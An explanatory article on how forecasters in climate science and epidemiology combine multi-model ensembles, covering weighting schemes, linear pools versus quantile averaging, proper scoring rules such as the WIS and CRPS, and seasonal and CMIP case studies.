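# Weighted combinations of forecasting models in climate science and epidemiology

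## How forecasts are combined and how the result is scored

A multi-model ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity from different models, or the single forecast that results from combining them. Climate scientists and epidemiologists both depend on such ensembles. Weigel notes in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relied heavily on them for its 2007 projections of warming. The practice is newer in public health. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, describe ensembles for influenza, dengue, West Nile virus and COVID-19. The longer-range COVID-19 predictions combined as few as four models, while the short-range ones combined more than 40.

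The models being combined are called component models. Each has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the combination. The weights normally add up to one, and usually none is negative. A forecaster with 20 models and no reason to favor any of them would give each a weight of 0.05. Much of the research on combining forecasts is about whether forecasters can do better than equal weights by using information about the models, such as their past accuracy or how similar they are to one another.

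Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of combining forecasts back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton observed that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true figure. They also warn about the word "ensemble", which weather forecasters use for many runs of one model, each from a slightly different starting state of the atmosphere. Those runs differ because small disturbances grow, while forecasts from different models also differ because the models use different equations and assumptions.

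*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forecasts, which describe "what will happen", from projections, which describe "what would happen if" an assumption held. A forecast of hospital admissions three weeks ahead can be tested after three weeks, but a projection that assumes 70% of adults take a vaccine may never be testable, because actual uptake may stop at 55%. Climate projections also depend on an assumed path of emissions, and their outcomes are decades away. Seasonal forecasters can at least use hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made without using what happened in them. Weigel says these usually cover 20 to 40 years. For warming over several decades, there are very few comparable past cases, and modellers have already used the observations to tune their models.

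### Where the weights come from

Equal weighting needs no past data. The U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and took their median, counting every team equally. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, call such a combination untrained.

A trained ensemble weights or selects its models based on their past performance. The founding example is a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

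Dynamic weights change as observations arrive. The case for them is that models' skill can change quickly. A model that fits the fast early growth of an epidemic may do badly once restrictions change how people mix, as *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) argues. In *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, McAndrew and Reich (2019) recomputed the weights on 21 influenza models every week of the season, using only that season's data. Because clinics report late, health authorities revise the newest figures for weeks, so a model may be judged against numbers that later change. McAndrew and Reich therefore pulled the weights towards equality, in effect by adding imaginary observations shared evenly among the models. The number of imaginary observations grew in proportion to the real data, so the pull stayed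 equally strong all season, whereas the influence of a starting assumption ordinarily fades as evidence accumulates.

Conditional weights vary with circumstances, according to a rule that the forecaster learns beforehand. Ray and Reich (2017), in *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, had noticed that simple models of past seasons often beat standard time-series models early in the American influenza season, and that the time-series models improved in mid-season. So they let the weights on three models vary with the week of the season, the current level of illness and how uncertain the models were, with a separate rule for each region and each quantity forecast. These weights also change during a season, but they can fall simply because of the time of year, whereas McAndrew and Reich's dynamic weights fall when a model has recently done badly.

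The labels are not quite standard. For instance, *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (2026) sorts epidemic ensembles into unweighted, performance-weighted and adaptively weighted, with no separate category for weights that depend on circumstances.

### Why an average helps

For forecasts that are single numbers, the benefit of averaging is a matter of algebra. Take any set of forecasts, their mean, and the outcome. Then

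average squared error of the models = their average squared distance from the mean + squared error of the mean.

Suppose two models forecast 2 and 6, and the outcome is 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The mean forecast is 4. Each model's forecast differs from it by 2, so the spread term is 4. The mean forecast misses the outcome by 1, so its squared error is 1. The spread term and this squared error add up to 5, the models' average squared error. To derive the rule, Weigel writes each model's error as its difference from the mean forecast minus the outcome's difference from the mean forecast, then squares and averages. The cross term vanishes because differences from a mean add up to zero.

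Since the spread term cannot be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the models' average squared error, and it is smaller by exactly the spread. More disagreement between models guarantees a more accurate mean only if their average squared error does not rise. Adding a third model that forecasts 20, for example, greatly increases the spread, but it also moves the mean to 9.3 and raises the mean's squared error from 1 to about 19.

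The comparison is also with the average model, so the best model may still beat the mean. In the example, the model that forecast 6 ties with the mean, and if the outcome had been 5.5 it would have beaten the mean, with a squared error of 0.25 against 2.25. Weigel states that some model always equals or beats the mean, which is wrong for a single outcome. If the outcome is 4, the mean is exactly right and both models miss by 2. He is still right in practice that models have different strengths in different places and for different quantities, and that nobody can usually say in advance which will be best.

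Over many forecasts, the mean tends to be a safe choice, with exceptions. Shandross and colleagues report that epidemic ensembles do not always beat their best component model, though they are typically more consistent. In one exercise on West Nile virus in the United States, a simple historical average of case numbers outperformed the ensemble and most of the models.

How much an average gains in the long run depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose there are n models, all unbiased and equally good, each with error variance s², and suppose the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs², which gives

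s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n.

With 28 models, the factor multiplying s² is 1/28, or 0.04, if their errors are unrelated, and 0.61 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging 28 such correlated models therefore reduces error less than averaging two unrelated ones. Adding more models would hardly help, because the factor can never fall below the correlation, r. Going from 5 models to 28 lowers it only from 0.68 to 0.61. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share, which averaging does not reduce at all.

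Such correlations are quite plausible, because modellers read the same papers and fit the same data. Weigel says the errors of real seasonal forecasting systems are often highly correlated and fail to cancel. The quality of a combination therefore depends on both the accuracy of its models and their independence, the degree to which their errors are unrelated.

### The best weights for two models

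If one model is better than another, equal weights waste some of its advantage. Bates and Granger worked out how far to lean towards the better one. Let the two models be unbiased, with error standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r between their errors. If the first gets weight w₁ and the second 1 − w₁, the variance of the combined error is

w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)r·s₁s₂.

Setting the slope with respect to w₁ to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

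w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

When the errors are uncorrelated, this reduces to weighting each model by one over its error variance. Correlation changes the weights a good deal. The results below are for a second model whose typical error is twice the first's (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2).

| Correlation r | Weight on model 1 | Weight on model 2 | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
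|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Model 1 alone has an error variance of 1, so equal weighting is worse than using the better model in every row. The weaker model has a best weight of zero at r = 0.5 and a negative one at r = 0.8. If model 1 forecasts 10 and model 2 forecasts 13, the combination at r = 0.8 is 1.33 × 10 − 0.33 × 13 = 9, below both forecasts. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?* why this can make sense. When two models' errors are highly correlated, the models tend to miss on the same side, and the less accurate one misses by more. The gap between their forecasts therefore indicates which way to correct and roughly how far. With two models, the weaker one's best weight is negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard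 deviation to the larger, here 0.5.

The forecaster has to estimate s₁, s₂ and r from past errors, and for similar models the formula is very sensitive to these estimates. With a correlation of 0.95, model 1 should get a weight of 0.98 if model 2's standard deviation is 5% larger than its own, but only 0.02 if its own is 5% larger. With a short record, the forecaster can easily misjudge which of two such models has the smaller standard deviation, and such mistakes can add more error than the weighting removes.

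The same approach works for any number of models, but combining 28 models requires estimating 28 error variances and 378 correlations, so forecasters commonly use cruder methods. Radchenko and colleagues say that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, and find that this makes the estimates more stable, although zero is an arbitrary cutoff. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlations and weighting each model by the inverse of its past squared error. Wang and colleagues describe Bates and Granger's variants of this method, some of which use only recent errors or discount older ones so that the weights can adjust as a model's skill changes.

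### Combining whole distributions

Most forecasts in climate science and epidemiology are now probabilistic, meaning that each model assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. The two standard ways to average such forecasts can give very different results.

For each possible value, the linear pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities that the models assign to an outcome at or below that value. Quantile averaging instead starts from each probability level, such as 75%, and takes the average of the values that the models give for that level. On a graph of cumulative probability, the linear pool averages the models' curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

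Suppose two equally weighted models forecast normal distributions, one with a mean of 10 and the other with a mean of 20, both with standard deviation 1. The probability that the outcome will be below 15 is almost 100% under the first model and almost 0% under the second, so the pool gives 50%. The pooled distribution has peaks at 10 and 20, with very little probability midway between them. Its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, 1 + 25 = 26, so its standard deviation is 5.1. Quantile averaging instead averages the models' values at each probability level. The medians, 10 and 20, average to 15, and the values at the 84% level, 11 and 21, average to 16. Repeating this at every level produces a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 1. Both combinations have the same mean, but the pool gives a 2% chance that the outcome will fall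 between 12 and 18, while the quantile average gives 99.7%.

Real models seldom differ this much. Howerton and colleagues use a milder pair, with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 7.5, and the pool gives 12.7. With the same weights, quantile averaging never gives a larger variance than the pool. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the comparison to other measures of spread, where quantile averaging can give the larger spread, but only in contrived cases.

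The two methods make different assumptions about why models disagree. Howerton and colleagues describe the pool as treating each model as an alternative future, so the combination should keep the disagreement as information about what might happen. Quantile averaging treats each model as a noisy estimate of one true distribution, so the disagreement is noise that should cancel out. For scenarios that will never occur as specified, they recommend choosing between the methods based on these assumptions, since no record of performance can show which is better.

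The extra width of the pool helps when models are overconfident, which Weigel represents as each having a range that is too narrow and off-centre. If the models are off-centre in different directions, pooling widens the range and brings its middle closer to the truth. In his simulations, a pool of such models could beat even the best of them. A mean of single-number forecasts cannot beat the best model over the long run if that model is good enough. Pooling brought no such gain when the models' ranges already reflected their true uncertainty. With real models, the choice of method therefore depends partly on how overconfident they are.

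Forecasters also modify both methods to guard against outliers. Instead of the mean, they can take the median of the models' values at each level. If three models give 90, 100 and 1,000 deaths, the mean is 397 and the median is 100. Howerton and colleagues describe a milder option for the pool, called trimming, in which the forecaster drops the highest and lowest of the models' probabilities at each value and averages the rest. This narrows the combined forecast. Dropping the middle probabilities instead widens it, which suits models that agree with one another too confidently. Epidemic forecasting projects usually collect a fixed list of quantiles from each team, such as 23 for COVID-19 deaths. Forecasters can average these quantiles directly, but to use the pool they first have to fill in the curve between the points.

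Training the weights on whole distributions requires a target other than squared error. Ray and Reich, like McAndrew and Reich, look for weights that make the weighted pool assign high probability to what actually happened, across all past forecasts. An older approach, Bayesian model averaging, instead weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data.

Bayesian model averaging and pooling can give very different weights. For example, two models might forecast the same 20 weeks. In 11 of the weeks the first gives the outcome a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.1, and in the other nine they swap. Bayesian model averaging, starting from even odds, gives the first model a weight of 0.98, because it assumes that a single model produced the entire record. The best weights for the pool are 0.56 and 0.44. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging tends towards putting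 all the weight on one model. Wang and colleagues count this as a drawback when none of the models is true, and few epidemiologists or climate scientists would claim that one of theirs is.

### Scoring a forecast

To compare combinations, researchers need to score each forecast in a way that does not reward dishonesty. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. If the score were the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, reporting 70% would score 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% would score 0.70. That score is improper because it rewards exaggeration. The logarithm of the same probability is proper because the honest forecast has the best expected score.

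The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, and it is minus infinity if that probability was zero. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, report that the CDC's influenza forecasting contest avoided this by cutting the score off at −10, which made it improper. Until the 2018/2019 season, the contest also used another improper variant, which gave credit for near misses.

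The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. It compares the forecast's cumulative probability curve, F(x), with the curve of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y, and adds up the squared gap between them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 for values at or above the outcome and 0 below it. Lower is better, and the units are those of the quantity itself. For a forecast that is a single number, the CRPS is just the absolute error.

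For the two models with means of 10 and 20, the better pooling method depends on the outcome. If the outcome is 10, matching one model's mean, the linear pool scores 2.6 and the quantile average 4.4. If the outcome is 15, halfway between the means, the linear pool scores 2.2 and the quantile average 0.23.

A score based on distance from the outcome can rank two forecasts differently from a score based on the exact probability they gave it. Bracher and colleagues compare a broad forecast of hospital beds with mean 60 and a narrower one with mean 80, when the true need turns out to be 190. The broad forecast gets a slightly better log score, because its longer tail gave 190 a little more probability. The narrower forecast gets a better distance-based score. A hospital manager might also prefer the narrower forecast, because its pessimistic case was 128 beds and the broad forecast's was 118,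 though planning for either number would have left the hospital badly short.

Epidemiologists use the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS, because neither the log score nor the CRPS can be computed exactly from a list of quantiles. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard in their field. In the form that Ray and colleagues use, the WIS is the average of the penalties for each quantile. For a quantile at level τ, the penalty is 2τ times its distance from the outcome if the outcome lies above the quantile, and 2(1 − τ) times that distance if the outcome lies below.

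For example, a forecast might have 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of 80, 100 and 130 when the outcome is 140. The outcome is 60 above the 25% quantile, which gives a penalty of 2 × 0.25 × 60 = 30. It is 40 above the median, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 40 = 40, and 10 above the 75% quantile, which gives 2 × 0.75 × 10 = 15. The weighted interval score (WIS) is the average of these penalties, (30 + 40 + 15)/3 = 28.3.

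The 28.3 can also be broken down using intervals, which give the score its name. The 25% and 75% quantiles enclose a 50% interval from 80 to 130. The width of that interval contributes 8.3 to the score, the outcome's falling outside it 6.7, and the error of the median 13.3. Had the outcome been exactly 100, the score would still have been 8.3, all from the width. A more confident forecast with quantiles of 95, 100 and 105 would have scored only 1.7 in that case, but 38.3 when the outcome was 140. The score thus penalizes vagueness and misplaced confidence on the same scale. The full version for COVID-19 deaths uses 23 quantiles, which are the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals.

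A WIS of 28.3 is hard to interpret by itself because the score is in deaths. A forecast that is 40 deaths too low is a small error for California but a huge one for Wyoming, and large states dominate any simple average of scores across states. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with that of a baseline, a deliberately naive forecast that any useful model should beat. For COVID-19, Ray and colleagues used a baseline whose central forecast is always last week's number, with a spread based on past week-to-week changes. The relative WIS is the model's WIS divided by the baseline's, so a relative WIS of 0.8 means the model's score is 20% lower than the baseline's.

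Teams skip some weeks and places, so a team that forecast only the quiet weeks would get an unfairly good score. To correct for this, Ray and colleagues compare every pair of models on the forecasts that both made, take the geometric mean of each model's score ratios, and divide it by the same figure for the baseline. Baselines differ between studies, so a relative WIS from one study can't be compared directly with one from another. *EpiFlow* uses a standard time-series model as its baseline, which may be harder or easier to beat than a baseline that repeats last week's number.

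Climate researchers more often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the reference's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as good as the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. A relative WIS of 0.8 corresponds to a skill of 0.2. The reference is often the climatology, which is how often each outcome occurred in past years. Weigel uses a version called the ranked probability skill score, which applies the idea of the CRPS to ordered categories such as cool, normal and warm seasons.

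Coverage is a narrower measure that checks only a model's stated uncertainty. It is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval, and it should match the interval's stated probability. If a model issues 80% intervals for 50 states, about 40 of the outcomes should fall inside. If only 25 do, the model is overconfident, and if 49 do, its intervals are too wide. A forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage with useless forecasts by giving 40 states an interval from zero to the entire population and the other ten an interval that is certain to miss. The WIS penalizes both the width of the first 40 intervals and the misses in the other ten.

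## Seasonal climate forecasts: weights learned from decades of hindcasts

Seasonal forecasters predict the average weather of the coming months, such as whether a summer will be warmer than usual. These averages can be predicted, even though individual days can't be forecast that far ahead, because the ocean changes slowly and influences the weather above it. The strongest influence is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall and temperature across much of the world. Decades of hindcasts make this a good field for testing weights, although a 40-year record includes only 40 examples of each season.

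### The superensemble

The best-known attempt to learn weights from past forecasts came from Florida State University. Krishnamurti, Kishtawal and colleagues (1999), in *Improved weather and seasonal climate forecasts from multimodel superensemble*, used multiple regression to set the weights, and called the result a superensemble. Krishnamurti, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, in *Superensemble Forecasts for Weather and Climate*, give the formula:

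S = Ō + Σ aᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄ᵢ).

Here Ō is the observed average over a training period, Fᵢ is model i's new forecast and F̄ᵢ is the average of its forecasts over the training period. Subtracting F̄ᵢ removes any constant bias. The weights aᵢ minimize the squared error over the training period. The group fits them separately for every variable, height and point on the global grid, which takes nearly 7 million coefficients. The weights can be negative and need not add to one.

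Their worked example is a three-day rainfall forecast for the western shore of Luzon, in the Philippines, during a typhoon in July 2002. About 110 mm fell in a day. The average of nine models was 52 mm, or 62 mm after correcting each model's bias, and the superensemble forecast was 102 mm. The weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.60, so some models counted far more than others. They added up to 1.82, so they also enlarged the models' departures from normal. Scaling the same weights to add up to one would have given only 68 mm, so most of the improvement in this case came from enlarging these departures rather than from favoring some models over others.

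The wind forecasts are consistent with this interpretation. Krishnamurti and colleagues found that about half of the superensemble's improvement appeared when they applied the regression to a single model. They also found that the regression can fail when the models are closely related, and adopted a more stable way of solving it.

The seasonal results were much weaker than those for daily weather, where four months of forecasts provide about 120 training cases. In one early seasonal test, the group trained weights for eight models on 1981–1988 and tested them on 1979 and 1980. For tropical winds, the superensemble had smaller errors than the models, but the models had been given the observed sea temperatures, which a real forecaster would not know in advance. For seasonal rainfall, the superensemble did only slightly better than climatology, and most of the models did worse.

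### DEMETER and the case for equal weights

The European project DEMETER instead pooled its models equally. *Development of a European Multimodel Ensemble System for Seasonal-to-Interannual Prediction (DEMETER)* (Palmer, Alessandri and colleagues, 2004) describes seven models of the ocean and atmosphere, all run on the same supercomputer. Four times a year, each model produced nine six-month hindcasts from slightly different starting conditions. The simplest multi-model forecast gave all 63 runs equal weight. All seven models covered 1980–2001, and a few went back further.

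The models had large biases. One model's forecasts three months ahead were on average 3.4°C too cold in the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. The researchers therefore measured each forecast as a departure from that model's own average. Pooled forecasts made three months ahead had a correlation of 0.89 with observed temperatures in that region. The single models ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, so the best one matched the pool.

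A forecaster who always knew which model was best would therefore have gained nothing from pooling there, but the best model varied with the starting month and lead time. Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, ranked seven models on El Niño forecasts for four starting months and two lead times. Six of the seven came first, or tied for first, in at least one of the eight cases. The model that ranked first most often had a correlation about 30% below the pool's in one of the other cases.

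Pooling helped more with probability forecasts. Hagedorn and colleagues used the Brier skill score, which compares the squared error of a forecast's probabilities with that of climatology. In forecasts of whether a tropical summer would be warmer than average, the seven models individually scored between −0.06 and 0.10, and the pool scored 0.20.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the pool had seven times as many runs. To separate the effect of using more models from the effect of having more runs, the researchers made 54 runs of a single model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and compared them with 54 runs drawn from all seven models. Over 1987–1999 the single model scored 0.170 and the mixture 0.222. About two-thirds of the difference came from better reliability; for example, events forecast with a 40% probability happened closer to 40% of the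 time. ECMWF's model was particularly good in the tropics, so this was a fairly demanding test.

### How a pool can beat its best model

Weigel attributes these gains to the overconfidence described earlier, in which a model's range is too narrow and off-centre. In his account, each season's outcome is a predictable signal, such as the warming that El Niño makes likely, plus chance variation. The runs of a perfectly reliable model would scatter around the signal exactly as much as real outcomes do. Adding more runs of an overconfident model cannot move the centre of its range to the signal, but adding runs of other models can help if the models' errors are unrelated.

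This is how a pool can beat a model that is better than its partners everywhere. Suppose the signal and the chance variation each have a standard deviation of 1. Models A and B both forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.6. A's centre differs from the signal by an error with standard deviation 0.6, B's by one with standard deviation 0.8, and the two errors are unrelated. B's forecasts are so overconfident that their 80% intervals contain only 45% of outcomes. Over many seasons, the forecasts would have these average CRPS values (lower is better):

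| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.79 |
| Model A | 0.71 |
| A and B pooled equally | 0.66 |
| Model A, recalibrated | 0.63 |
| A and B, recalibrated and combined with the best weights | 0.61 |
| A perfectly reliable model | 0.56 |

B is barely better than climatology, yet adding it to A improves the forecast. A pool of very many models like B would score 0.56, the same as a perfect model. A pool of two perfectly reliable models would also score 0.56, no better than either alone. But if the errors of A and B had a correlation of 0.9, their pool would score 0.73, worse than A alone.

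Weigel adds that a poor model improves the combination only if its fault is overconfidence. A model that cannot simulate El Niño lacks part of the signal, so adding it to models that can would reduce skill. This risk is the main argument for unequal weights.

The table also includes recalibration, a remedy that takes less computing. The forecaster multiplies a model's central forecast by one factor and its spread by another, choosing both from hindcasts. For model A, the best factors are 0.74 and 1.87. The recalibrated forecast is reliable but loses some of the signal. A season with a true signal of +2 would get a central forecast of about +1.5 on average. A pool of many independent models can become reliable without that loss.

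In the example, recalibrating A works better than pooling it with B. Weigel reports that in real systems, too, a recalibrated single model is in many cases as good as a multi-model ensemble or better, because there are few models and their errors are related. He recommends using recalibration and pooling together.

### The challenge from El Niño forecasts

Smith, Du and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic skill in ensemble seasonal forecasts*, dispute the claim that a multi-model ensemble beats its best member. They used hindcasts for 1960–2005 from ENSEMBLES, the project that followed DEMETER. They turned each model's runs into a smooth distribution and blended it with climatology, which corrects much of its overconfidence. Then they paired ECMWF's model, the best for El Niño, with each of three others at equal weight, using forecasts started in November.

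Adding the Kiel model to ECMWF's made the forecast worse in each of the first seven months, lowering the probability density at the actual outcome by 12% to 20%. Adding the Met Office's model made no clear difference in those months. Smith and colleagues write that every pairing was worse than ECMWF alone over that period, but their figures include small gains for the Met Office pairing in months two to four, all within sampling error. Adding ECMWF's model to the Met Office's, which was the weaker of the two, improved the average score at all 14 lead times.

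Smith and colleagues also argue that averaging can reduce squared error through cancellation without improving the probabilities. This objection doesn't apply to the DEMETER results that use the Brier score, which is a proper score of probabilities. The disagreement more likely arises because Hagedorn and colleagues pooled raw, overconfident models, while Smith and colleagues had already corrected theirs. The studies also cover different ranges of cases, and one model can outperform the others on El Niño forecasts without doing so everywhere. Finally, Smith and colleagues identified the best model from the same seasons they used to score it, which overstates its advantage because a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which model to choose.

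### How many years the weights need

Weigel describes an experiment on how much data is needed to learn useful weights. It combined forecasts of June–August temperature for 1960–2001 from two DEMETER models, one from ECMWF and one from the Met Office. Averaged over the globe, the equally weighted combination was substantially better than either model. Weights learned at each grid point from 40 years of hindcasts did better still, but those learned from fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

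A rough calculation helps explain why 20 years of data are needed to weight even two models, although their weights add up to one and only a single number must be learned at each place. Let D be the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' forecasts, w the best weight for the first model, and s the standard deviation of the error that remains with that weight. Equal weighting adds D²(w − ½)² to the average squared error. A weight estimated by regression from n years adds about s²/n, because the estimate is never exactly right. Learning the weight therefore reduces the average squared error only if D²(w − ½)² is larger than s²/n.

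If s equals D, weights learned from a 20-year record beat equal weights only if w is above 0.72 or below 0.28. With 10 years the limits are 0.82 and 0.18, and with 40 years they are 0.66 and 0.34. If chance dominates the weather and s is twice D, 20 years is enough only if w is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Each additional model adds a free weight, which adds roughly another s²/n to the expected squared error. DEMETER's seven models would need six free weights, but they have only 22 years in common. Hagedorn and colleagues gave the shortage of training data as one reason for studying the equally weighted pool first.

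DelSole, Yang and Tippett (2012), in *Is unequal weighting significantly better than equal weighting for multi‐model forecasting?*, used seasonal hindcasts from five models to look for places where unequal weights would help. They compared a combination that gives every model the same weight with one whose weights are free. Free weights always fit past data at least as well, so they tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. The test does not depend on any particular way of choosing the weights. They could not reject equal weights over 75% of the globe for temperature and 90% of the land for rainfall.

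They concluded that unequal weights may help only over a relatively small part of the globe. But failing to reject equal weights is weak evidence that they are best, since a real difference can go undetected in a short record. In the two-model calculation, with 20 years and s equal to D, a best weight of 0.80 is far enough from one half for learned weights to beat equal weights on average, yet a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

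DelSole and colleagues also count a weight of zero on every model as equal weighting, so their test groups places where no model has any skill with places where a plain average is best. Because seasonal rainfall is hard to predict over much of the land, some of the 90% is probably made up of places where no model has skill. Forecasters there should use climatology rather than any combination of the models.

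### A study in which weights won

Wanders and Wood (2016), in *Improved sub-seasonal meteorological forecast skill using weighted multi-model ensemble simulations*, found much larger benefits. They used 1982–2012 hindcasts from four models in the North American Multi-Model Ensemble (NMME) to predict rainfall and temperature over two-week periods. They fitted regression weights for 22 large regions, separately for each starting month and lead time, and tested them on years left out of the fitting. The weighted forecasts had higher correlations with observations than the equal-weight average or any single model. Six years of training were enough for rainfall and 11 for temperature. They concluded that optimal weights "will always be superior" to equal ones.

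That is too strong, given Weigel's result, but the two findings can be reconciled. Wanders and Wood learned weights for whole regions, where local noise matters less than at single grid points. Weighting can also improve more on an equal-weight average when the models differ more in quality, and theirs differed a good deal. One was so poor at temperature extremes that it spoiled the equal-weight average.

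With few training years, the regression forecast better without negative weights, because it had less freedom to fit noise. With more data, negative weights sometimes helped. For rainfall in South Africa six months ahead, one model tended to predict the opposite of what happened, and a large negative weight on it produced a useful forecast. Such a weight is hard to trust, because a model may be consistently wrong for a physical reason, but with four models, 22 regions and many lead times, some will look consistently wrong by luck.

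Some of the models predicted unusually wet conditions for the Horn of Africa during the 2011 drought, and the equal-weight average was poor. The weighted forecasts, trained without that year, were much better, but the model with the largest weight in the non-negative version outperformed that combination.

### What forecasting centres do

The main operational systems do not weight their models by accuracy. *Seasonal Forecast Multi-Model Ensemble* (Calmanti and Dell'Aquila, 2025), a draft review for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service, describes how the service combines eight centres' models every month. It weights each model's average forecast so that all eight contribute equally to the variance of the combination. Each weight is the square root of the models' average variance, divided by that model's own standard deviation. If two models' forecasts had standard deviations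 of 0.5°C and 1°C, their weights would be 1.58 and 0.79, and after weighting both would have a standard deviation of 0.79°C. This stops the most variable model from dominating, but it also amplifies the least variable one, whether or not its forecasts are accurate.

The NMME corrects each model's bias and then counts every run equally. A model with 30 runs therefore has three times the weight of a model with 10.

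Calmanti and Dell'Aquila find the strongest case for combining models in the tropics. Over Europe, the combination does not always beat the best single model, and they advise users to test the models for their own purposes. Forecasts for the North Atlantic also complicate Weigel's account, because ensembles there can predict the real atmosphere better than they predict their own individual runs. This suggests that the models' signals are too weak relative to their noise. Improving such a forecast requires a stronger signal, and widening its spread further would not help.

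Users with a specific purpose often select models. For wheat yields in Argentina, researchers kept the best three of ten forecasting systems, and the three came from both the Copernicus and North American collections. A study of global crop yields used whichever model had performed best at each location, and this beat the simple average. This method works poorly for river forecasts because neighbouring parts of a river basin could get their rainfall from different models, and the basin's water budget would no longer balance. Hydrologists have therefore preferred a simple average.

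## Global warming to 2100: weights for accuracy and independence

Seasonal forecasters needed about 20 years of hindcasts to weight even two models. Climate scientists projecting the temperature in 2100 have no comparable record and many more models to weight. Most of these models come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments, including simulations of the past and projections under several emissions paths. Its third phase, CMIP3, supplied about 25 models for the IPCC's 2007 report. CMIP5 and CMIP6 followed, and *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the current phase. More than 30 centres are expected to contribute to it, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on CMIP7.

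### An ensemble of opportunity

Climate scientists call this collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because nobody designed it to sample the possible ways to model the climate. Weigel notes that its make-up depends on how many modelling centres exist and on their budgets and priorities. Not every CMIP3 model ran every emissions path, and for two of the three main paths the spread of projected warming depended strongly on which models were included.

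The collection may also be too narrow. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, observes that most groups submit only their best model, all calibrate to the same observations, and none deliberately builds an extreme model. He suspects that modellers feel safer when their results for quantities nobody can measure directly are close to those of other models.

Many of the models also share code. *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017) lists the components of the CMIP5 models. Norway's NorESM1-M used the same atmosphere and land models as the American CCSM4, but a different ocean model. Australia's ACCESS1-0 used a British atmosphere model. The sharing continued in CMIP6, where the three largest families of related models make up about 70% of the ensemble, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024).

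Knutti cites estimates that the 25 or so CMIP3 models behaved like only five to ten independent ones. A weak correlation between models' errors is enough to produce such a loss. By the formula given earlier for the error of a mean, the mean of 25 equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.17 is no more accurate than the mean of five whose errors are uncorrelated.

A projection for 2100 cannot be checked until the model that made it is out of use and most of the decisions that relied on it have been made. Shorter tests, such as weighting the models with data up to 1990 and checking the result against 2020, rarely work. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) explain why in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. The observational records before 1990 are short and often poor. Thirty years may be too little for the effect of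 emissions to stand out from internal variability, the part of climate variation that arises by chance. Modellers know what happened after 1990 and have used that knowledge to build their models. There is also only one observed outcome, which is not enough to judge a method when chance plays a large part.

### One model, one vote

Climate scientists have usually counted every model equally and read the spread of the projections as the uncertainty, an approach they call model democracy. Knutti traces the phrase to Vladimir Kattsov, who spoke of "the end of model democracy" at an IPCC meeting in 2006. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) still describes equal treatment as the prevailing practice, despite growing evidence that it is not the best one.

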